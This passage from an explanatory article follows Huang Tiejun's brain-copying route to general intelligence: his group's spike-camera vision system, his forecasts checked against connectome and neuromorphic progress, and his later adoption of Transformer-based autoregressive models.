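For the 2022 paper the group also built a vision system out of spiking networks. They stuck the letters P, K and U on the blades of a fan turning at 2,400 revolutions a minute. The system had to hit photographic paper above a chosen letter with a laser, and it hit the K. A still background produces spikes at a regular rhythm. The model synapses in the first network settle down under regular input and respond to changes, so only the spikes from moving objects get through. A layer of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons then picks out the moving objects, further stages track them and predict their paths, and a last network recognises the letters.

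The system ran on ordinary computer processors and scored 96% on a standard measure of tracking accuracy. Huang and colleagues wrote that it handled the camera's 40,000 readings a second in real time, though their table of tracking results gives a speed of 20,811 hertz. They argued that a conventional network would fall behind because it would first have to turn the spikes into images, but they did not run one for comparison.

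Their boldest claim is that the system could follow an object a kilometre away moving at 100 times the speed of sound. The calculation assumes that only the speed across the field of view matters. The fan's letters moved at 30 metres a second, three-quarters of a metre from the lens, and the distant object would cross the view at a similar rate. But it would have to be more than a thousand times as large as the letters to cover as many pixels.

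The group released *SpikeCV*, an open-source software platform, in 2023. The portable version of the camera takes 20,000 readings a second, half as many as the first chip. Neural networks now reconstruct better pictures than the two basic methods, but *High-speed and High-quality Vision Reconstruction of Spike Camera with Spike Stability Theorem* (2024) describes them as generally too complex to run in real time on small devices. *MADSNet* (2026) reconstructs pictures with a spiking network and attention, a technique that deep learning made popular.

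*High-Speed Full-Color HDR Imaging via Unwrapping Modulo-Encoded Spike Streams* (2026) presents a prototype for scenes with very bright and very dark parts. Each pixel's count restarts from zero when it is full, like a car's odometer, and the system later works out how many times that happened. Standard colour cameras fill in missing colours by blending neighbouring pixels. This goes wrong if the neighbours' counts have restarted a different number of times, so the designers arranged the colour filters in a new pattern.

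Some cameras are faster than the spike camera. *Spatiotemporal Flux Probing for Single-Photon Videography* (2026) reports 100,000-frame-a-second video of two foam bullets bursting a balloon, made with a sensor that detects single photons. Its method also works on spike camera recordings. Huang and his colleagues had described an ideal version of their design that would detect single photons, with a threshold so low that every photon causes a spike.

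### From a retina to a brain

The camera supports part of Huang's case. His group took a mechanism from biology, built it with standard chip technology, and ran it about a thousand times as fast as the original. He hoped for the same from a neurocomputer.

The designers kept the fovea's one-to-one wiring and firing threshold but dropped the leak and the slow chemistry of living cells, so they did not copy the fovea in the way Huang wanted to copy the brain. The integrate-and-fire model dates from 1907, and the published circuit does not seem to need anything from the detailed modelling of 2015 and 2016. That modelling may well have given the group the idea, but the camera is a better example of borrowing a principle, as Luo Jiebo and Poo Muming recommended, than of copying the brain.

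The designers also knew what a camera is for, and could check its pictures against those from an ordinary camera. Someone who copies a piece of cortex has no such reference for what each part should produce. The camera's pixels also work independently, so a faulty one spoils only a single dot. In the brain, what a neuron does depends on thousands of others, and building a camera could not test whether engineers can reproduce that.

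## Did general intelligence turn out to need a copied brain?

Huang argued for copying the brain partly because he doubted that artificial neural networks on ordinary computers would reach AGI. In 2017 he gave three reasons: their model neurons were too simple, people had designed their structures, and they lacked dynamic behaviour, the activity that a living network keeps up and changes by itself.

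Huang also thought ordinary computers were poorly suited to simulating anything the size of a brain. Storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses would take 100 terabytes of memory, and real-time simulation would need the computing power of about 100 Sunway TaihuLight supercomputers. He did not rule ordinary computers out, but in 2019 he and his colleagues wrote that networks simulated in software would be hard to scale up, and that machines designed around neural networks were the inevitable choice.

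### Ordinary computers caught up

The networks grew anyway. OpenAI's GPT-2, released a few months before that 2019 paper, had 1.5 billion adjustable weights, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. Huang's Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence began working on large models that year, according to *一场关于AI创新与未来的对话* (贾, 2026). Its Wudao 2.0 had 1.75 trillion weights by June 2021, though it used only some of them for any one input.

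A single TaihuLight had about 1.3 petabytes of memory, thirteen times what Huang's calculation requires, so memory was never the main obstacle to simulating a brain. The shortage of computing power was brief. A hundred TaihuLights could do roughly 10^19 operations a second. The 100,000 Nvidia chips that Elon Musk's xAI installed in Memphis in 2024 could in theory do about ten times as many, though with less precise numbers.

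In the same year, researchers at Fudan University reported simulating 86 billion spiking neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most AI developers use. The simulation ran dozens of times slower than a real brain. Its large-scale wiring came from brain scans, which show bundles of fibres but not the connections between individual cells. Computers could therefore roughly simulate a whole brain well before anyone had the detailed brain map that Huang wanted to run as a simulation.

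Huang was right that neural networks would get their own hardware. But engineers built chips that multiply large tables of numbers quickly, which suit the simplified networks he had doubts about.

### The three objections and the Transformer

In June 2017, a month after Huang's panel in Beijing, a team at Google published the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models. A Transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it scores how relevant the earlier tokens are, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to mix in information from the earlier tokens.

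Language models learn by predicting the next token. If a model assigns probability p to the token that comes next, its error is −log₂ p, so the error is 2 bits when p is 1/4 and 1 bit when p is 1/2. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average error over an enormous amount of text. A model that produces each token from the ones before it is called autoregressive.

Two of Huang's three complaints apply to the Transformer, which has simple units and a structure that people designed. He had a point about the units. *Research on General-Purpose Brain-Inspired Computing Systems* (Qu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) cites work showing that one detailed model neuron can compute about as much as an artificial network five to eight layers deep. But the same finding shows that engineers can make up for simple units by using more of them.

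The objection about dynamics has held up better. A single pass through a Transformer runs straight from input to output and then stops. But when the model writes, each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next. Models that reason at length before answering rely on this loop, which gives them a kind of dynamics without spikes.

In July 2025, experimental models of this kind from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. That score is enough for a gold medal, and later models are stronger. Their abilities don't come from prediction alone, because developers also train them with rewards for good results.

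These results are strong evidence that difficult abstract reasoning does not require a copied brain. Robotics is weaker evidence against Huang's old view, because robots still fall short of people at everyday physical work, and quick, flexible action was what he admired in the fly. But many robotics companies now adapt large models to control movement without needing a map of a nervous system.

### The forecasts

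Huang's own forecasts are not due yet. He also passed on two from other people, and their dates have gone by.

| Forecast | Made by | Due | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the brain within "dozens of years" | Huang, 2017 | No fixed date | Open |
| Fine map of the human brain within 20 years | Huang and colleagues, 2019 | About 2039 | Open |
| Machine close to the brain in structure and far beyond it in performance, in about 20 years | Huang and colleagues, 2019 | About 2039 | Open |
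| Fly, zebrafish, mouse and marmoset brains mapped within 10 years | International workshop, 2016 | 2026 | Fly mapped, mouse and marmoset not |
| BrainScaleS machine of 500 to 5,000 wafers | BrainScaleS plans, as reported by Huang and colleagues | 2022 | Not built |

The two forecasts from 2019 are hard to reconcile. If mapping the human brain takes most of the twenty years, little time remains to build a machine from the map, let alone train it.

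The fly is the clear success. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium, led from Princeton University, published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. The imaging, which had impressed Huang in 2019, took only three days. Software then traced the cells through the images, and people spent an estimated 33 person-years correcting its mistakes.

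The American programme that Huang cited met its goal of mapping a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. The results, published in April 2025, covered about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. A whole mouse brain is around 500 cubic millimetres, so this was about 0.2% of it. Researchers had also imaged the whole brain of a zebrafish larva and traced part of its wiring.

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. The largest complete map grew from the roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986 to the fly's 139,255 in 2024, doubling about every four years. To reach the human brain by 2039, it would have to double about every nine months. The images of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, published in 2024, took up 1.4 petabytes, and the whole brain is more than a million times as large. Better software could greatly speed up the tracing, but laboratories would still have to slice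 and photograph all that tissue.

Still, the fly maps have given Huang's method its best support so far. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a model of part of the fly's visual system, taking the connections from a wiring map. They then used standard deep learning methods to tune the unknown properties of its cells and synapses until the model could detect motion. Its neurons behaved much like real ones, consistent with 26 earlier studies. This is Huang's sequence of mapping, building and training, on a small scale. But the researchers knew which task to train the model on, and nobody has an equally clear task for general intelligence.

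BrainScaleS, the Heidelberg machine, fell far short of the plan. According to Huang and colleagues, the 500-wafer version would hold 500 million neurons and could simulate a human brain in real time because its circuits run 10,000 times as fast as nerve cells. But they also described the existing machine as having 200,000 neurons on each wafer, and at that density 500 wafers would hold only 100 million.

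The second step has a deeper problem, because a small, fast machine could do the work of a large, slow one only if each circuit took turns being hundreds of different neurons, storing and reloading the state and connections of each. Each BrainScaleS circuit models a single neuron and holds its state as a voltage. The machine's speed lets researchers run a small network through a year of activity in under an hour, which is useful for studying learning, but it doesn't make the network any larger. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which paid for the machine, ended in September 2023 without simulating a whole human brain in the detail it once hoped for.

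Other neuromorphic computers have grown faster. Intel's Hala Point had 1.15 billion artificial neurons in 2024, and Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey had more than 2 billion in August 2025, using about 2,000 watts. Darwin Monkey has about 2% as many neurons as a human brain, and fewer than six doublings would close the gap. A machine with as many neurons as a brain therefore looks quite possible by 2039, but without a map of the brain, nobody would know how to connect them.

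### Spiking networks move towards deep learning

Spiking networks have remained hard to train. Deep learning calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the error, then adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces it. A spiking neuron either fires or doesn't, so a small change to a weight usually has no effect on its output, and the calculation gives no direction for the adjustment. Engineers usually get around this by treating the jump at the firing threshold as a smooth slope during training. *Recent advances and future prospects in brain-inspired artificial intelligence research* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes this method and reports that deep spiking networks still handle long sequences poorly and need a lot of computation.

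The other common method is to train an ordinary network and convert it. As Qu and colleagues explain, engineers keep the weights and replace each unit with an integrate-and-fire neuron whose firing rate stands for the unit's output. To represent 0.37, a neuron could fire in 37 of 100 time steps. With only 10 steps, the closest it could get is 0.4, so making the converted network more accurate also makes it slower.

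Conventional chips also handle spikes badly. Biological neurons rarely fire more than 100 times a second, and simulations typically advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so at most about 1% of the neurons fire in each step. The processors exchange a few scattered messages and then wait for one another, 10,000 times per simulated second. Qu and colleagues found that spreading a network of fixed size over more GPUs works poorly for this reason. This supports Huang's complaint about computers, but it also helps explain why researchers with plenty of GPUs preferred networks without spikes.

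Spiking language models now exist. In September 2025 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation released SpikingBrain, in versions with 7 billion and 76 billion weights. Its developers started from Qwen, an ordinary Transformer made by Alibaba, rather than from a brain map. They changed Qwen's attention mechanism, encoded its internal signals as spikes and trained it further on GPUs. SpikingBrain can start answering very long prompts much faster than a standard Transformer, mainly because of the new attention mechanism. The spikes could save energy on suitable chips.

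Brain-inspired chips have also moved toward conventional deep learning. SpiNNaker 2, the successor to the Manchester machine, adds deep-learning accelerators, and on Intel's Loihi 2 a spike can carry a whole number, which makes it more like the output of an ordinary artificial neuron. Yang and colleagues, who want more brain-inspired research, credit large Transformers with laying the technical foundation for AGI. They argue for learning from the brain mostly as a way to make AI use less energy and keep learning after training.

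### Huang changes route

Huang and ten co-authors took a position between his old one and his new one in the review *Brain-inspired artificial intelligence research* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2024). They observed that deep learning was becoming less like the nervous system while succeeding at vision and language. They thought it surpassed people only in a statistical sense, and still recommended imitating biology more closely. They also suggested that fully understanding the brain's intelligence might show what to give machines, although Huang had called this order of work backwards in 2019.

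By 2026 he was much more definite. In an interview with the Chinese science outlet The Intellectual, available in English as Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, he said that people had found a route that works, which was to train Transformers to predict the next token. He dated the breakthrough to 2018, the year of OpenAI's first GPT. His 2019 paper on brain-like machines doesn't mention GPT, so he seems to have recognised the breakthrough only later.

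The occasion was a paper in *Nature* on Emu3, his academy's model for text, images and video. Emu3 turns all three into tokens and predicts them one after another. It represents a picture of 512 by 512 pixels as 4,096 tokens, each chosen from 32,768 learned patterns. 晋 (2026), in *以统一架构让AI学会“接龙” 我科学家为人工智能打造“通用大脑*, quotes Huang comparing the prediction process to a game in which players keep adding the next block. The academy also adapted Emu3 to robot actions, and Huang said it did as well as specialised models on a test of long sequences of tasks.

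On the 2017 panel, Huang said his route to AGI might not be the only one. In 2026 he described his academy's consensus that autoregression was the only path that worked for every kind of data. That claim is too strong. He argued that diffusion models, which start from noise and gradually remove it, can't capture the relationships between words. But in February 2025, researchers at Renmin University and Ant Group had released LLaDA, a diffusion language model that performed about as well as an autoregressive model of similar size.

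Huang also said that AGI already exists "to a certain extent". He was using the term for a system that can do a wide variety of tasks as people do, and he thought large models were already more capable than many humans. If AGI has to be aware of itself, he considered it unachieved or at least an open question. He attributed this stricter meaning to the people who coined the term in the 1990s. But Mark Gubrud, who used it in a 1997 paper on military technology, wrote that such systems need not be conscious or modelled on the brain. The stricter meaning is closer to how Huang had earlier defined AGI, since his definition often included self-awareness. Nobody has shown that they have built a self-aware machine by any method, so the success of language models doesn't settle whether self-awareness would require copying the brain.

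### What he kept and what he replaced

Huang has kept much of his early argument. He told The Intellectual that building comes first and explanation later, again citing the Wright brothers' aeroplane, and that people who waited for a complete theory might not have AI in 300 years. He still holds that structure determines function, and that experience then shapes the structure. According to 贾, he told an audience in June 2026 that AI develops along two lines, data and structure, and gave the human brain and the Transformer as examples of structure.

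The Transformer now fills the role that the cortex had in Huang's earlier plan. In 2017 he wanted to copy the design that evolution had produced because he thought human designers were likely to get it wrong. The Transformer is a human design, and its developers did not need a connectome, neuromorphic devices or spikes. Huang now sees evolution in the training, where each wrong prediction changes the model a little. This makes his position easier to act on, but it gives up the main reason for imitating the brain closely.

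Work on other networks also makes abilities seem to depend less on structure than he suggests. Yang and colleagues cite work in which improved recurrent networks, which carry a running summary forward instead of looking back at every token, matched or beat Transformers on very long sequences. If quite different structures can learn similar abilities from the same data, copying one particular structure, whether a Transformer or a brain, matters less.

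Huang said in the interview that he had once believed theory had to come first. "I used to think that way myself", he said. He gave no date, but he probably meant the years before he changed his mind in 2014, because building before understanding was the central idea of the writings in which he proposed the neurocomputer. He also gave a neater history of AI in the interview than he had earlier. He said that before 2018 designers had mostly controlled the logic of their systems, but in 2019 he had used deep learning as his example of engineers getting good results that they couldn't explain.

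Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, shared the stage with Huang in June 2026 and drew a different lesson from the aeroplane. In 贾's account, Wang said that understanding and building always advance in turns. His view fits the history of large models better than the idea that one must come before the other, because researchers have repeatedly measured how performance changes with size and data and used the results to plan the next model.

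Huang still learns from biology. In a discussion with reporters that month, published as 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026), he complained that robots waste effort processing thirty images a second, each with a million pixels. A person in the dark can notice a single flash of light, he said, and a robot should respond the same way, with one neuron and a short chain of reactions. His spike camera is based on this idea, but he now wants to use the idea to improve a trained model of the world.

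His academy is also simulating the heart from its cells up. Huang said that surgeons at Beijing's Anzhen Hospital were already using a simulation that included the interactions between heart muscle cells. 智东西's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体，图灵奖得主：2050机器智能将主宰世界* (2026) reports that the academy released an AI model for neuroscience and a large collection of brain data at its June conference.

At the same discussion, he made a new forecast that robots might match the everyday competence of a person who does physical work within two or three years. That would be 2028 or 2029, ten years before his brain-like machine was due. He named energy use and understanding of the physical world as the difficulties, and did not mention a brain map.
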